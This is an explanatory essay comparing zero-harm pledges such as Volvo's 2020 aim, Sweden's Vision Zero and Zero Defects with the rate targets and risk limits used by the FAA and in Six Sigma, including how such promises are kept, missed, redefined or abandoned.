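# Zero-harm pledges and rate targets as corporate safety commitments

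## What a zero pledge and a rate target each promise

A safety commitment is a public promise by a company or agency about the harm its products or operations may do. Carmakers, airlines, mining companies, builders and hospitals make them, as do governments for whole road networks and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence. Some organisations promise that nobody will be killed or hurt. Others promise a measured rate of harm, a limit on risk, or specific protections.

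In an announcement datelined 18 July 2008, Volvo Cars set the aim that by 2020 "no-one should be killed or injured in a Volvo" (The Auto Channel, *Volvo Aims for Zero Accidents*, 2008). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States, was by then working to cut deaths on commercial flights from 8.9 per 100 million people on board in fiscal year 2007 to 4.4 by fiscal year 2025, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Aviation Safety* (2023). A single death in a Volvo would break Volvo's pledge, but the FAA could meet its target even if some people died. The department estimated that the 2023 limit of 4.9 per 100 million amounted to 42 deaths.

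A zero pledge also gets harder to keep as a carmaker sells more cars, whereas a rate target allows deaths to rise in proportion to miles driven. If deaths happen independently at an average rate of r per mile, the expected number of deaths over N miles is rN, and the chance of having none is about e^(−rN). At one death per billion miles, a fleet that drives a billion miles a year has a 37% chance of a year without deaths. A fleet of the same cars that drives five billion miles a year has less than a 1% chance, even though its average death rate per mile is the same.

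### The forms of commitment

Those miles are a measure of *exposure*, the amount of activity in which a harm could occur, such as hours worked, miles driven, flights flown or queries answered. Commitments differ mostly in whether they account for exposure.

A *zero pledge* is a promise or stated goal that a given harm will not happen. The best-known case is Vision Zero, Sweden's road policy. In *This is Vision Zero*, the Swedish transport agency, Trafikverket, bases the policy on the standpoint that "no-one should be killed or suffer lifelong injury in road traffic". That sentence doesn't include a year. A zero pledge with a year attached, like Volvo's, is a *dated zero pledge*.

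A *rate target* divides harm by exposure, as the FAA does. The most common one in workplaces uses the *recordable injury rate*, which is the number of injuries an employer is legally required to log, divided by hours worked. American firms usually state it per 200,000 hours, roughly what a hundred full-time employees work in a year, so a site with three recordable injuries in 600,000 hours has a rate of 1.0.

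A *count ceiling* sets a maximum number of harmful events in a period, whatever the exposure. The US Department of Transportation's *FY 2026 Performance Plan* (2025) sets a ceiling of 25 pipeline incidents involving death or major injury. A fixed ceiling becomes stricter when activity grows and looser when it shrinks, which is why the FAA gave one up. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, says that an American programme called Safer Skies had aimed to reduce fatal accidents in general aviation (private and other non-airline flying) to 350 in 2007. From fiscal year 2009, the FAA instead counted fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours. Its *FY 2012 Portfolio of Goals* gives the reason that a rate reflects how much people are flying.

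When a harm is too rare for its rate to be measured, an organisation can adopt a *risk limit*, a maximum estimated probability. The owner of a chemical plant might promise to keep the chance of a release that kills people outside the fence below one in a million per year. No one could wait long enough to check this against the plant's accident record, so the promise depends on the accuracy of the engineers' calculations.

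The remaining forms concern what an organisation does, not how much harm results. A *safeguard commitment* is a promise that specified protections will be in place and working. The Swedish Road Administration's *Management by objectives for road safety work* (2008) proposed that by 2020 every new heavy vehicle should have emergency braking and 99% of people in cars should wear seat belts, along with about ten other targets. It estimated that together these measures would save 250 of the about 460 people killed on Swedish roads each year, and so proposed a count ceiling of 220 deaths for 2020. A *conditional commitment* has the form "if X happens, we will do Y", as when an AI developer promises to pause work on a model if its safeguards are not ready. A *conduct pledge* is a promise never to take a certain action oneself, so a drone maker that promises never to arm its aircraft can keep its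 pledge even if its customers arm them.

Organisations mix these forms freely. For airline safety, the FAA listed its desired outcome as no accident-related deaths on commercial aircraft in the United States. Directly beneath that, it listed a limit of 6.2 deaths per 100 million people on board in 2018, and it measured itself by this rate.

### The parts of a commitment

Any of these promises can be taken apart into the same pieces. The table does this for the opening pair.

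| Part | Volvo's 2008 aim | The FAA's airline target |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Death or any injury | Death |
| Whose harm counts | People in a Volvo | Passengers, crew, ground staff and bystanders; air taxis and private flying are outside it |
| Measure | None given | Deaths per 100 million people on board |
| Level | Zero | 4.4 |
| Deadline | 2020 | Fiscal year 2025, with a step for each year before |
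| Who checks | Nobody named | The FAA together with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents |
| What follows a miss | Nothing specified | No fixed penalty; the figures feed into staff evaluation |

A numerical target can still lack a baseline and indicators. When Europe's aviation regulator announced a goal of improving helicopter safety by 50% in ten years, its certification director gave neither, as reported in AirMed&Rescue's *EASA sets new safety targets*. Because the target doesn't specify which quantity should improve by 50%, it is less definite than Volvo's zero pledge.

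A few words can determine how much harm a pledge covers. Volvo's aim never covered pedestrians hit by its cars. In a later account, Volvo Cars dated the vision to 2007 and worded it as nobody "killed or seriously injured in a new Volvo car", which leaves out minor injuries and, depending on what "new" means, most of the Volvos on the road. The FAA's goal for commercial space launches is a starker example. The agency's stated outcome was no deaths from launches, but its measure counted only harm to the "uninvolved public", a group defined expressly to exclude crew and paying passengers, so the agency could record zero even if everyone aboard a rocket died.

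Whether a year counts as safer than the last can depend on the measure. *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, reports that fatal airline accidents fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, and the fatal-accident rate fell by 60%, while the number of people killed rose. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), uses an index of fatality risk, which nearly tripled from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025. Two crashes accounted for more than three-quarters of the 2025 deaths on board. Someone could therefore have kept a promise of fewer fatal accidents per flight that year while breaking a promise of fewer deaths.

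A rate target's denominator and units also need checking. For mid-air safety, the FAA set a limit of 20 serious losses of separation (aircraft closer together than the rules allow) per thousand losses of separation of any kind, and recorded 24.54 in the first year. Because the denominator counts all losses of separation rather than flights, the rate would improve if minor losses became more common. The Department of Transportation's plan for 2026 carries the airline target forward as 4.4 deaths "per million persons on board". Taken literally, that is a hundred times looser than the old target, though it is presumably a misprint.

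A limit can be so far above the usual rate that meeting it is no real test in most years, and a single accident can then decide whether it is met. From fiscal year 2018 to 2022, the US airline death rate never exceeded 1.4 per 100 million people on board, while the limits fell from 6.2 to 5.2. The midair collision of 29 January 2025 killed 67 people, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Strategic Plan FY 2026–2030*. If 42 deaths correspond to a rate of 4.9, about 860 million people were on board in a year, and 67 deaths at that volume would be a rate of 7.8. Traffic would have to have grown by more than three-quarters for the collision alone to stay within that year's limit of 4.4.

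Deadlines are often ambiguous. "By 2020" might mean that deaths stop in 2020 and never resume, or that nobody will ever die in a car built from 2020 on. A slide in *Expected Benefits of New Technologies*, by Volvo's Anders Eugensson, uses a third wording, nobody killed or injured "in the year 2020". With that wording, someone could at least count the result when the year ended.

A safety commitment also depends on who counts the failures. The FAA promised that no cyber attack would disable or significantly degrade a mission-critical system, and it left its own incident-response team to decide by consensus whether one had. Its airline target is more reliable in this respect, because a separate body investigates crashes and deaths are hard to overlook.

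### Four readings of "zero"

People who say "zero" may be forecasting that there will be no deaths, setting a target for judging managers, naming a direction of effort with no level at which it is acceptable to stop, or stating that no number of deaths is morally acceptable. A single death proves the forecast wrong and means the target has been missed. It is consistent with the direction of effort as long as the trend is downward. It doesn't contradict the moral statement, though it is a reproach to those who made it.

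Volvo's one sentence has been read in all four ways, and the same executive contributed to three of them. Jan Ivarsson, the company's head of safety strategy, gave the moral reading in a release that also called 2020 Volvo Cars' "short-term target". He said the company could not accept that people die merely because they want to get from A to B. He added that the aim was to come so close to zero that a single accident would count as a disaster, which is slightly weaker than a pledge of zero. CarAdvice's *Volvo’s ‘zero fatalities from 2020’ mission a vision, not a target* reports that he later told Australian journalists the vision gave the company a "very firm direction" but was "not a target, it's a way of thinking". The same article also treated the idea as a feasible forecast, because the risk of serious injury in a Volvo crash had fallen from 10% to 2% over two decades. The Swedish Road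 Administration had treated the pledge as a target in 2008, and cited the matching year in support of its own choice of 2020. Volvo Cars now states the aim without a year.

Much of the academic dispute over zero in workplaces is about the same ambiguity. Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017), in *Vision Zero*, defend zero as a process, a "journey" that starts from the assumption that all accidents are preventable. They count holding people accountable for reaching zero as one misuse of the idea, and they think critics who blame zero for punitive management and concealed injuries are mostly describing that misuse. Sherratt and Dainty, in *Responses to the Vision Zero Articles*, are not persuaded. They ask why zero accidents is not the goal if every accident is preventable, and why the name includes zero if it is not the goal.

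The defenders can define zero as they wish, but they cannot control how site managers understand it, and here the evidence favours the critics. Sherratt (2014), in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry*, studied the publicity of five large contractors and talked to people on their sites. She found that zero was treated as "both a philosophy and a target", and that head offices and sites held different versions of it. Sherratt was not opposed to zero, and concluded that it had a necessary place in the industry. The way a company treats a manager after an accident is a more reliable guide to what zero means than the company's vocabulary. If an accident costs a manager her bonus, zero is a target at that site, even if the company's website calls it something else.

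### Kept, missed, redefined, abandoned

Suppose a ferry company promises in 2015 that no passenger or crew member will die or suffer a serious injury aboard its ships in 2025. If 2025 passes without such a casualty, the company has *kept* the pledge as first worded. If a winch crushes a deckhand's arm that June and the company admits in its annual report that it fell short, it has *missed* the pledge. If the company instead announces that the pledge always covered only passengers, or was a vision and never a target, it has *redefined* the pledge by changing its wording or status so that the deckhand no longer counts. If the company withdraws the pledge in 2023, because the board has lost faith in it or prefers a rate target, it has *abandoned* the pledge. A pledge that simply disappears from the website also counts as abandoned.

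A change of wording counts as a redefinition only if it lets the organisation avoid a miss. The FAA's move from a count to a rate for general aviation doesn't qualify, because the agency applied the new measure to later years and soon reported missing it, with 1.17 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours against a limit of 1.11. Sweden missed its interim target of at most 270 road deaths in 2007 by a wide margin. The Road Administration reported that the country had taken too few effective measures, that whoever set the figure had neither consulted nor obtained commitments from those who would have to deliver it, and that a concentrated effort had come too late.

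It is harder to say how often organisations end up under each label. There appears to be no complete census of safety pledges that records their original wording and eventual results. In Finland alone, some 440 workplaces belong to a network committed to zero accidents, and few of them will ever be the subject of a case study. The record consists of well-documented cases and may over-represent failures, because journalists cover famous promises that collapse and disasters lead to inquiries, while a modest target met on time gets little attention. Some companies publicise their successes and quietly delete the rest, which biases the record towards successes, though probably less strongly. Comparing the two main forms is also difficult because many of the best-documented rate targets belong to public agencies that must publish their results every year, while many of the zero pledges belong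 to companies that need not. A difference in outcomes may therefore owe as much to who made the promise as to how they worded it.

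## The case for promising zero

In the early 1990s, Swedish car drivers died at a rate of 5.8 per billion kilometres travelled and pedestrians at 44.6. The rate was 0.07 for trains and zero for commercial airlines. *The Vision Zero and its Consequences* (Belin, Johansson and colleagues, 1997), an extract from the government memorandum that set out the policy, offers a partial explanation. Railways and airlines had developed on the premise that no accident causing serious injury should occur, while road safety depended on drivers behaving sensibly. Luck could explain a few years without an airline death in a small country, but it is a poor explanation for an eightyfold gap between cars and trains. Swedish officials could therefore present zero as the standard that already applied nearly everywhere else. Trafikverket writes that in working life and in rail, shipping and air travel, it "goes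 without saying" that accidents should not kill anyone.

### Roads for people who make mistakes

Since 1982, Swedish policy had been that road deaths and injuries should fall continuously. Belin and colleagues concluded that eventually there would be none. This doesn't strictly follow, since a falling number can level off above zero, but the policy named no level at which to stop. Their moral basis for the conclusion was that "it can never be ethically acceptable that people are killed or seriously injured" on the roads. They set no date, and thought it neither possible nor very useful to work out when Sweden would reach zero or what that would cost. The goal did not cover minor injuries or damaged cars.

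The moral claim appeals to a sense of proportion. The Swedish brochure *Vision Zero: from concept to action* describes road deaths as a punishment for "a simple mistake in traffic". A driver who glances at the radio for two seconds has done something wrong, but nobody thinks that she or the cyclist she hits deserves to die for it.

If people are bound to make mistakes, someone else has to stop the mistakes from killing them. Swedish traffic law required road users to take care to avoid accidents but put no matching duty on those who designed the roads. Tingvall and Haworth (1999), in *Vision Zero - An ethical approach to safety and mobility*, write that under such rules at least one road user has by definition broken the law after any crash, so the legal system has someone to blame and nothing obliges anyone to change the road. Under Vision Zero, road users must still follow the rules, but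 when they fail to, whether through ignorance, unwillingness or inability, the designers have to take further steps to prevent deaths. The designers include carmakers, legislators and the police as well as road engineers.

Belin and colleagues wanted engineers to start from the force a human body can take without death or serious injury. They drew one curve for how often crashes happen at each level of force, and another for the risk of lasting harm at each level. Deaths and serious injuries occur where the curves overlap. Engineers can shrink that overlap by making violent crashes rarer or by helping people withstand them. Protecting people in a crash is often easier than preventing the crash, because a car can leave the road for many reasons but can injure its occupants in only a few ways.

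Speed matters most because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. A car has 2.8 times as much energy at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h. Tingvall and Haworth proposed long-term maximum speeds for different kinds of road, assuming that cars are well designed and everyone wears a seat belt.

| Possible collision | Maximum speed | What would allow a higher speed |
|---|---|---|
| Car with pedestrian | 30 km/h | Keeping people on foot away from traffic |
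| Car with the side of another car | 50 km/h | Taking one road over or under the other |
| Car with oncoming car | 70 km/h | A barrier between the two directions |
| Car with roadside only | 100 km/h or more | More forgiving roadsides |

Suppose a two-lane country road has a limit of 90 km/h, no central barrier and no deaths in the past five years. An engineer who works from accident records would leave it alone and spend the money on roads where people have died. One who works from the table would see that an ordinary lapse can kill there, and would have to either cut the limit to 70 or separate oncoming traffic. Sweden's best-known way of separating traffic is the 2+1 road, which has three lanes, with the middle lane alternating between directions, and usually a barrier between opposing traffic. A timeline from Trafikverket dates the first one to 1998, the year after Parliament adopted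 Vision Zero. Safety cameras followed in 2007 and a new set of speed limits in 2008.

At a roundabout, drivers who would have crossed each other's path fast and at right angles have to slow down and merge, and they may well collide more often. Tingvall and Haworth accept that a safe junction might have more accidents than a dangerous one, provided that none of them does lasting damage. A road authority with a target for accidents per million vehicles would count such a roundabout as a failure, while one with a target for deaths would not. Some of the benefit therefore comes from choosing the right harm to count, which an authority can do without promising zero.

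A target of zero gives the work no natural stopping point. Officials who have a ceiling of 270 deaths and get down to 265 have met their target, so they can put off treating a dangerous country road. Belin and colleagues expected zero to change the question from "what can we do?" to "what must we do?" Tingvall and Haworth argued that a society may not trade lives for mobility, so how fast people travel has to depend on how safe the roads and cars are. People who want to go faster can either pay for barriers or accept lower speeds.

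### Zero Defects

Philip Crosby also argued for zero, but from nearly the opposite view of human beings. In a 1987 profile in The Christian Science Monitor, *He thought he was wrong once, but he was mistaken*, he said that "people do not make mistakes" when given proper training, information and support. Crosby had been quality manager for the Pershing missile at the Martin Company's plant in Orlando, Florida, where the first Zero Defects programme began in 1962.

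A missile factory was a likely place for the idea to arise. In its company history *Zero Defects* (2018), Lockheed Martin, Martin's successor, recalls that aircraft makers in the Second World War tolerated minor defects to speed up production, because mechanics could fix them during routine maintenance. A rocket doesn't return for maintenance, and it has a great many parts. If a rocket has a thousand essential parts and each is 99.9% likely to be sound, independently of the others, the chance that all are sound is 37%. With ten thousand parts, it is about one in 22,000.

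Manufacturers commonly worked to an "acceptable quality level", the percentage of faulty items a buyer would accept. Crosby argued that managers who set such levels encourage defects, and that the belief that everyone makes errors becomes a "self-fulfilling prophecy". For example, a supplier who may deliver one bad valve in a hundred has little reason to find out why that one is bad. After a few years, the buyer could be ordering spare valves and paying people to sort out the bad ones, having forgotten that the 1% began as a concession. Miller (1970), in *An Analysis of Zero Defects Programs and Employee Motivation*, cites an estimate that American industry spent about 70% of its quality budget on the results of failure and only 5% on prevention.

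Miller also noticed that people excuse their own errors as human but don't excuse the dry cleaner who irons the crease into the side of their trousers. A rate that sounds strict can also allow a great deal of harm when exposure is large. PMI's *I'm the guru who was wrong*, an interview with Crosby, includes an estimate that if banks were right 99.9% of the time, they would deduct 22,000 cheques an hour from the wrong accounts.

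A Zero Defects programme usually opened with a rally, where executives, union leaders and a government speaker addressed the workforce. Workers could sign a card pledging to strive for zero defects, and those who did got a pin. Managers rewarded good work with plaques, letters home or lunch with an executive, but not with money. James Halpin, Martin's director of quality, reasoned that workers paid a bonus for doing a job properly would conclude that the company had never really expected it. Firms were supposed to post results for groups, and to measure individuals only to find people to praise.

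The US Department of Defense's *A Guide to Zero Defects* (1965) paired the slogan with ordinary numerical targets. It advised managers to set attainable goals for each workshop's defects or scrap costs and to treat them as steps towards zero.

By the department's account, the most impressive and lasting results came from "error-cause removal", which General Electric devised. Workers wrote on a form whatever was causing them to make errors, and managers had to fix it or explain why they couldn't. *Zero Defects Part II* (David Crosby, 2009) explains that this differed from a suggestion scheme because workers only had to identify the problem, and management had to find the solution. Supervisors could deal with about nine in ten reports themselves. One man who replaced fluorescent tubes carried his ladder on top of the cart that held them and sometimes broke a few. He asked for hooks on the side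 of the cart and broke fewer tubes once he had them. A sheet-metal worker was spoiling large sheets because his machine stood too close to a wall. His supervisor found that the cramped space was also dangerous, and the plant gave the large sheets to other machines until it could move the wall.

Neither man needed a better attitude, and the department found that most of the causes workers reported lay in tools, facilities and procedures that management controlled. The better Zero Defects programmes therefore worked in practice on much the same principle as Vision Zero, regardless of Crosby's views on human error.

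The programme spread quickly among military contractors. The Army's missile command adopted it and the Pentagon promoted it. The Pentagon kept Zero Defects out of contracts and insisted that it was voluntary, but firms that depended on Pentagon orders may not have felt entirely free to decline. An official of the United Auto Workers endorsed it on the grounds that companies were rewarding good work and not harassing people for their mistakes. By the time the Department of Defense published *Zero Defects* (1968), a collection of papers on the subject, it was running programmes throughout its own activities, and the movement had an American Society for Zero Defects.

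Martin reported 54% fewer defects in two years, and a naval shipyard reported that its errors had fallen from 43.8 a week to 13.2. These are large improvements, but the organisations were reporting on themselves, and Miller, who collected the figures and was sympathetic, could find no long-run data. The figures also don't separate the effect of aiming at zero from the effect of practical fixes such as putting hooks on carts, and a firm could have handed out the forms without the pledge cards.

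David Crosby writes in Quality Digest that enthusiasm faded in the mid-1970s. He blames rival approaches such as Total Quality Management, the Baldrige quality award and the ISO 9001 standard. The award and the standard date from 1987, so they can't explain a decline that began a decade earlier. Philip Crosby was still prospering as a consultant in the 1980s, when some 200 of America's 500 largest companies hired him to train their managers.

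Joseph Juran, a rival consultant who, like W. Edwards Deming, disdained Crosby's approach, gives a more damaging account in *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States-Part 2*. He says some consultants in the 1980s exhorted workers to make no mistakes, which appealed to managers who blamed careless workers. By his account, most quality problems came from management and technology, and companies dropped the exhortation after it caused "a lot of divisiveness". Juran doesn't name Crosby, and Crosby himself said that workers were only doing what management wanted. But the risk of blaming workers was there early on. The preface to the Pentagon's 1968 collection traces most defects to "dispirited persons", three years after the department's own guide had pointed to tools and procedures. A manager who believed the preface would have kept the pledge cards and neglected the forms.

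### Commitment or target

The argument for zero is simplest when the harm is to a company's own workers. Paul O'Neill, who became chief executive of the aluminium maker Alcoa in 1987, made zero injuries the company's goal. A chief executive who set a goal of fifty injuries would have to announce it to the workers who would suffer them, none of whom has agreed to be injured. Such an executive may privately expect fifty injuries but could hardly call that number the goal.

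If zero is a target for the year, a site that has an injury on 4 January has already failed, and its managers can appear to meet the target only by keeping the injury out of the records. Gerard Zwetsloot therefore distinguishes between zero as a commitment and zero as a target. Someone committed to preventing injuries has as much reason to act on 5 January as before, and has more information to act on. Tingvall and Haworth made the same point about roads in 1999, writing that zero "is not a target to be achieved by a certain date".

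A commitment of this kind can be empty, since no number of injuries would show that the company had broken it. The Swedish version partly fixes this with one of the ethical rules that Tingvall and Haworth list for designers. Whenever someone is killed or seriously injured, the designers must take the steps necessary to avoid a similar event. An outsider can check whether they did. If a third car has hit the same bridge pillar and the pillar is still unprotected, the road authority has broken its commitment, even in a year when deaths fell. A company that calls zero a commitment but has no such rule is asking for a good deal of trust.

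### Goals that nobody expects to reach

The Swedish philosophers Karin Edvardsson Björnberg and Sven Ove Hansson think it can be rational to aim at something you don't expect to achieve, though many people disagree. In their view, the purpose of setting a goal is to get people to act in ways that bring it closer, and an unreachable goal can do that. For it to work, people need to know what the goal is, be able to tell how far away it is, be able to get closer, and want to.

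Vision Zero does fairly well by this standard. The meaning of zero deaths is clear, Sweden counts its road deaths every year, and barriers and lower speeds reduce them. Its lack of a deadline is a weakness, because nobody can say whether progress is too slow. The goal of zero probably motivates some people more than others. An engineer may find it inspiring, while a site manager who has never had a year without injuries may dismiss it.

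For an unreachable goal to be worth setting, partial success also has to be worth having. A country that prevents nine-tenths of its road deaths has saved most of the people it set out to save, whereas someone who jumps nine-tenths of the way across a ravine would have done better not to jump.

This defence works best when there are also nearer goals. Sweden set interim ceilings on deaths, and Pentagon contractors set defect rates for each workshop. Both used these interim targets to judge their progress, and the goal of zero to explain why they had to continue after meeting them.

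### The price of the last death

Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road-safety researcher, raised the most serious objection to Vision Zero, that if a society spends without limit on one risk, people will die of others. According to Belin and colleagues, Swedish calculations in the 1990s valued the prevention of a road death at SEK 12.9 million. A planner who used that figure would turn down a barrier that cost SEK 50 million for each life it saved. Another rule that Tingvall and Haworth list is that life and health "can never be exchanged for other benefits", and a planner who took it literally would build the barrier. But if a hospital could have used the same money to prevent a death for every SEK 10 million, building the barrier saves one person instead of five. Raising the money through taxes doesn't avoid the problem, because it leaves households with less to spend on their own health and safety.

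The objection gets stronger as the number of deaths falls, because planners will usually have taken the cheap measures by then and the remaining deaths cost more to prevent.

One reply is that the pledge doesn't require anyone to spend without limit. Belin and colleagues left for further discussion how Vision Zero should affect economic calculations and the balance between road safety and other goals. A government can hold that no number of road deaths is acceptable and still begin with the measures that save the most lives for the money. It can also leave a safety barrier unbuilt this year because a hospital needs the money more. This reply seems right, but it gives up the rejection of cost-benefit analysis, which supporters have valued. A research report for the Connecticut General Assembly (2007) describes Vision Zero as explicitly rejecting such analysis in road-safety policy. Officials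 who compare the barrier with the hospital are doing a form of it, though they are weighing lives against other lives rather than against travel time.

Supporters can also point out that some measures, such as lowering a speed limit, need little public money and mostly make journeys longer. Lost time has an economic cost too, so Elvik's point still applies, but slower journeys lead to hospital deaths less directly and less certainly than hospital budget cuts do. Costs can also fall. Belin and colleagues expected the new design principle to create demand for new and effective solutions, and if engineers can build the barrier for a fifth of the price, the conflict with the hospital goes away. But nobody can count on that in advance, and a government with zero goals for both roads and hospitals still has to fund them from the same budget.

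The money a carmaker spends on safety comes from its shareholders or customers, and seldom from a hospital, so Elvik's objection has less force when shareholders pay. When customers pay, the objection still applies in a different form, because some buyers will keep driving their old cars for longer if a safer one costs much more, and the old cars are more likely to kill them.

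## The case for rate targets and risk limits

A company that sets a rate target above zero admits that some people will still be hurt. The admission is awkward but useful, because the company has to decide how much harm to accept and what it would cost to accept less. An airline accepts some chance of a crash whenever it flies, even if it has pledged zero harm. Passengers can see roughly how large that chance is if the airline publishes a rate.

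A rate also shows partial progress. Soon after the FAA began measuring private flying by fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, it reported a rate of 1.17, which was over its limit. The rate for fiscal year 2024 was 0.68, according to the US Department of Transportation. Both years would count as failures under a zero pledge, which would not show that the risk per hour had fallen by about 40%.

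Rates also make comparisons fairer. Airlines registered in Africa had only seven of the world's 51 accidents in 2025, but they make few flights. Their rate was 7.86 accidents per million flights, according to ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport*, about six times the world average of 1.32 that Airways reports.

Outsiders can check a rate if someone publishes the harm and exposure figures used to calculate it. The target that American regulators and airlines adopted in 1997 shows how much this check can reveal.

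### Eighty per cent in ten years

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. The first official goal was zero accidents, which the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, declared at a summit that the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) dates to 1996. The idea was probably older, since GAO lists an FAA document from February 1995 with "Zero Accidents" in its title.

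The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security, chaired by Vice President Al Gore, then chose a number it thought more realistic. Its *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) recommended cutting the rate of fatal accidents by a factor of five within ten years. The rate had fallen steeply between 1950 and 1970 but had been flat for two decades while traffic kept growing, so unless the rate fell, crashes would rise with the number of flights. Boeing projected that by 2015 an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week. GAO estimated that if the accident rate didn't change, traffic growth could raise fatal commercial accidents in the United States from six a year to nine by 2007.

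The FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pursue the goal. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, describes its method in AeroSafety World (2007). The team began with the three kinds of accident that killed the most people: pilots flying a sound aircraft into the ground, crashes on approach and landing, and loss of control in flight. For the first kind, analysts wrote out the sequence of events in ten thoroughly investigated crashes and listed measures that might have interrupted it. They scored each of the 106 measures for effectiveness. A second group asked whether each was technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations, quick enough, achievable without lengthy rule-making and acceptable to the public. Similar exercises produced 192 ideas for approach and landing and 292 for loss of control, which the groups merged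 into a much shorter list of projects.

Another group ranked the surviving projects. It scored every accident in the record for severity and estimated how much each project would reduce the risk of each accident. As a simplified example, suppose a terrain alarm would have had a 60% chance of preventing a crash that killed everyone on board. Its benefit for that crash is 0.6. If it would certainly have prevented another crash that killed a tenth of the people on board, its benefit for that one is 0.1. The sum of these figures is the project's estimated benefit, which the team could compare with its cost.

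By October 2007 the team had completed 40 of its 65 projects. It estimated the cost to government and industry at $540 million over 13 years, and expected the average cost of accidents to fall from $90 to $32 per flight, saving more than $670 million a year. The team left out expensive measures that would have added little safety. A planner who had promised zero accidents would have found leaving them out hard to justify, but the choice is consistent with Elvik's objection to unlimited spending on one risk.

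As crashes became rarer, airlines looked for problems in flights that had ended safely. US Airways copied data from its flight recorders and found that many of its planes were approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, too fast and too steeply. The FAA changed the approach procedure, although none of these approaches had caused a crash.

### What happened by 2007

The FAA aimed to bring the three-year average of fatal accidents per 100,000 departures to 80% below its 1994–96 level by fiscal year 2007, according to the agency's *Goal Descriptions*. In June 2006 the agency still believed the country was on pace, according to AviationPros' *U.S. on Pace to Cut Accidents by 80%* (2006). After a crash in Lexington, Kentucky, FAA administrator Marion Blakey said the agency had "known for a while" that it would miss its target, FlightGlobal reported.

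The preliminary figure for fiscal year 2007 was 0.022, against a target of 0.010. The Department of Transportation marked the goal "Not Met" in *Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met*, where it also admitted missing its target for road deaths. The road death rate had fallen from 1.7 per 100 million vehicle-miles in 1996 to 1.4 in 2007, but it had levelled off, and the department decided to examine the different kinds of road death separately. Reporting only that people were still dying on the roads would not have shown that the rate had levelled off.

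The department described the airline result as a 63% drop, and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette as about 65%, but neither figure matches the rates. If 0.010 represents an 80% cut, the starting rate was about 0.05, and a fall from 0.05 to 0.022 is about 56%. The newspaper's figures, one fatal accident in nearly 2 million departures at the start and one in about 4.5 million at the end, give about the same result. The 63% may refer to the number of accidents or to a different baseline. Readers can spot the discrepancy only because both sources printed the rates.

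Some other accounts of the decade are more favorable. Matthews gave an estimated 73% reduction in risk, a Commercial Aviation Safety Team chart shows 82%, and the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* gives 83%.

| Source | What fell | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | Fatal accidents per 100,000 departures, three-year average | 1994–96 to 2007 | 63% as stated, about 56% from the rates |
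| AeroSafety World | Risk, as estimated from the team's completed measures | To September 2007 | 73% |
| Commercial Aviation Safety Team | Fatal-accident rate, five-year average | 1996 to 2007 | 82% |
| FAA | Fatality risk | 1998 to 2008 | 83% |

Both figures above 80% use a different measure or averaging period from the one the FAA had promised to use. The FAA missed the target as first worded, but fatal accidents and deaths still fell sharply over the decade. Commercial flying averaged six fatal accidents and 266 deaths a year in 1994–96, and two fatal accidents and 28 deaths a year in the last three years of the decade.

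It is harder to say how much of this the target achieved. The baseline years were unusually bad. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* lists one death in 1993, 380 in 1996 and eight in 1997. The safety team received its first full analysis in November 1998, so its work can't have caused the drop in 1997. Airlines had also fitted improved terrain alarms to about 4,000 aircraft by the end of 1999, before the FAA issued its rule requiring them. NHTSA (2016), the American road-safety regulator, credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities as well as the team's work.

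The risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has roughly halved every ten years for five decades, according to a study that Werfelman (2024) reports. If the risk would have kept falling at that rate anyway, little of the 56% fall was due to the programme. But the commission had found American accident rates flat for twenty years, and if they would have stayed flat, most of the fall was due to the programme. Its effect was probably somewhere between the two, since the team sped up some measures that airlines were already adopting and organised others that they might have neglected.

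### A new measure and a looser limit

The FAA had also promised to maintain the lower rate in fiscal year 2008, but that year it changed the measure instead. Its *Portfolio of Goals FY 2008* (2008) replaced fatal accidents per departure with deaths per 100 million people on board, on the grounds that the new rate was easy to understand and measured the risk to an individual.

By early October, the only fatal airliner accident in the United States in 2007 had been the death of a mechanic who fell while trying to close the door of a parked Boeing 737. A fatal-accident rate counts his fall the same as the loss of a full aircraft. The safety team preferred a third measure, *fatality risk*, which adds up the share of people on board who died in each accident and divides the total by the number of flights. ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview* shows that, by this method, 62 fatal accidents on larger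 US airliners between 1987 and 2000 were equivalent to 43.9 accidents in which everyone on board died.

| Event | Fatal accidents | Full planeloads | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 people on a regional jet die | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| All 300 people on a large jet die | 1 | 1 | 300 |
| One of 200 people on board dies in turbulence | 1 | 0.005 | 1 |

The limit that came with the new measure is harder to defend. For fiscal year 2008, the FAA's *FY09 Portfolio of Goals* gives a ceiling of 8.7 deaths per 100 million people on board and a preliminary result of 0.4. With some 700 million people on board, that ceiling would have allowed about 60 deaths, more than in any year from 2002 to 2007. The FAA had replaced a target it couldn't meet with a limit it was very unlikely to exceed. It had openly admitted missing the 2007 goal, but it effectively redefined its promise to hold the lower rate through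 2008.

### Six Sigma

Manufacturers can set rates far stricter than this. The best-known target of Six Sigma, a quality programme associated with the electronics company Motorola, is 3.4 *defects per million opportunities*, where an opportunity is anything that could go wrong in a product. A factory that makes 500 circuit boards with 200 soldered joints each and finds two bad joints has two defects in 100,000 opportunities, or 20 per million.

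Sigma is the symbol for the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread around their average. Suppose a shaft should be 10 mm thick and fits if it is within 0.06 mm of that. If the standard deviation is 0.01 mm, each limit is six standard deviations from the target. As long as the average stays at exactly 10 mm and the thicknesses follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about two shafts in a billion will be too thick or too thin.

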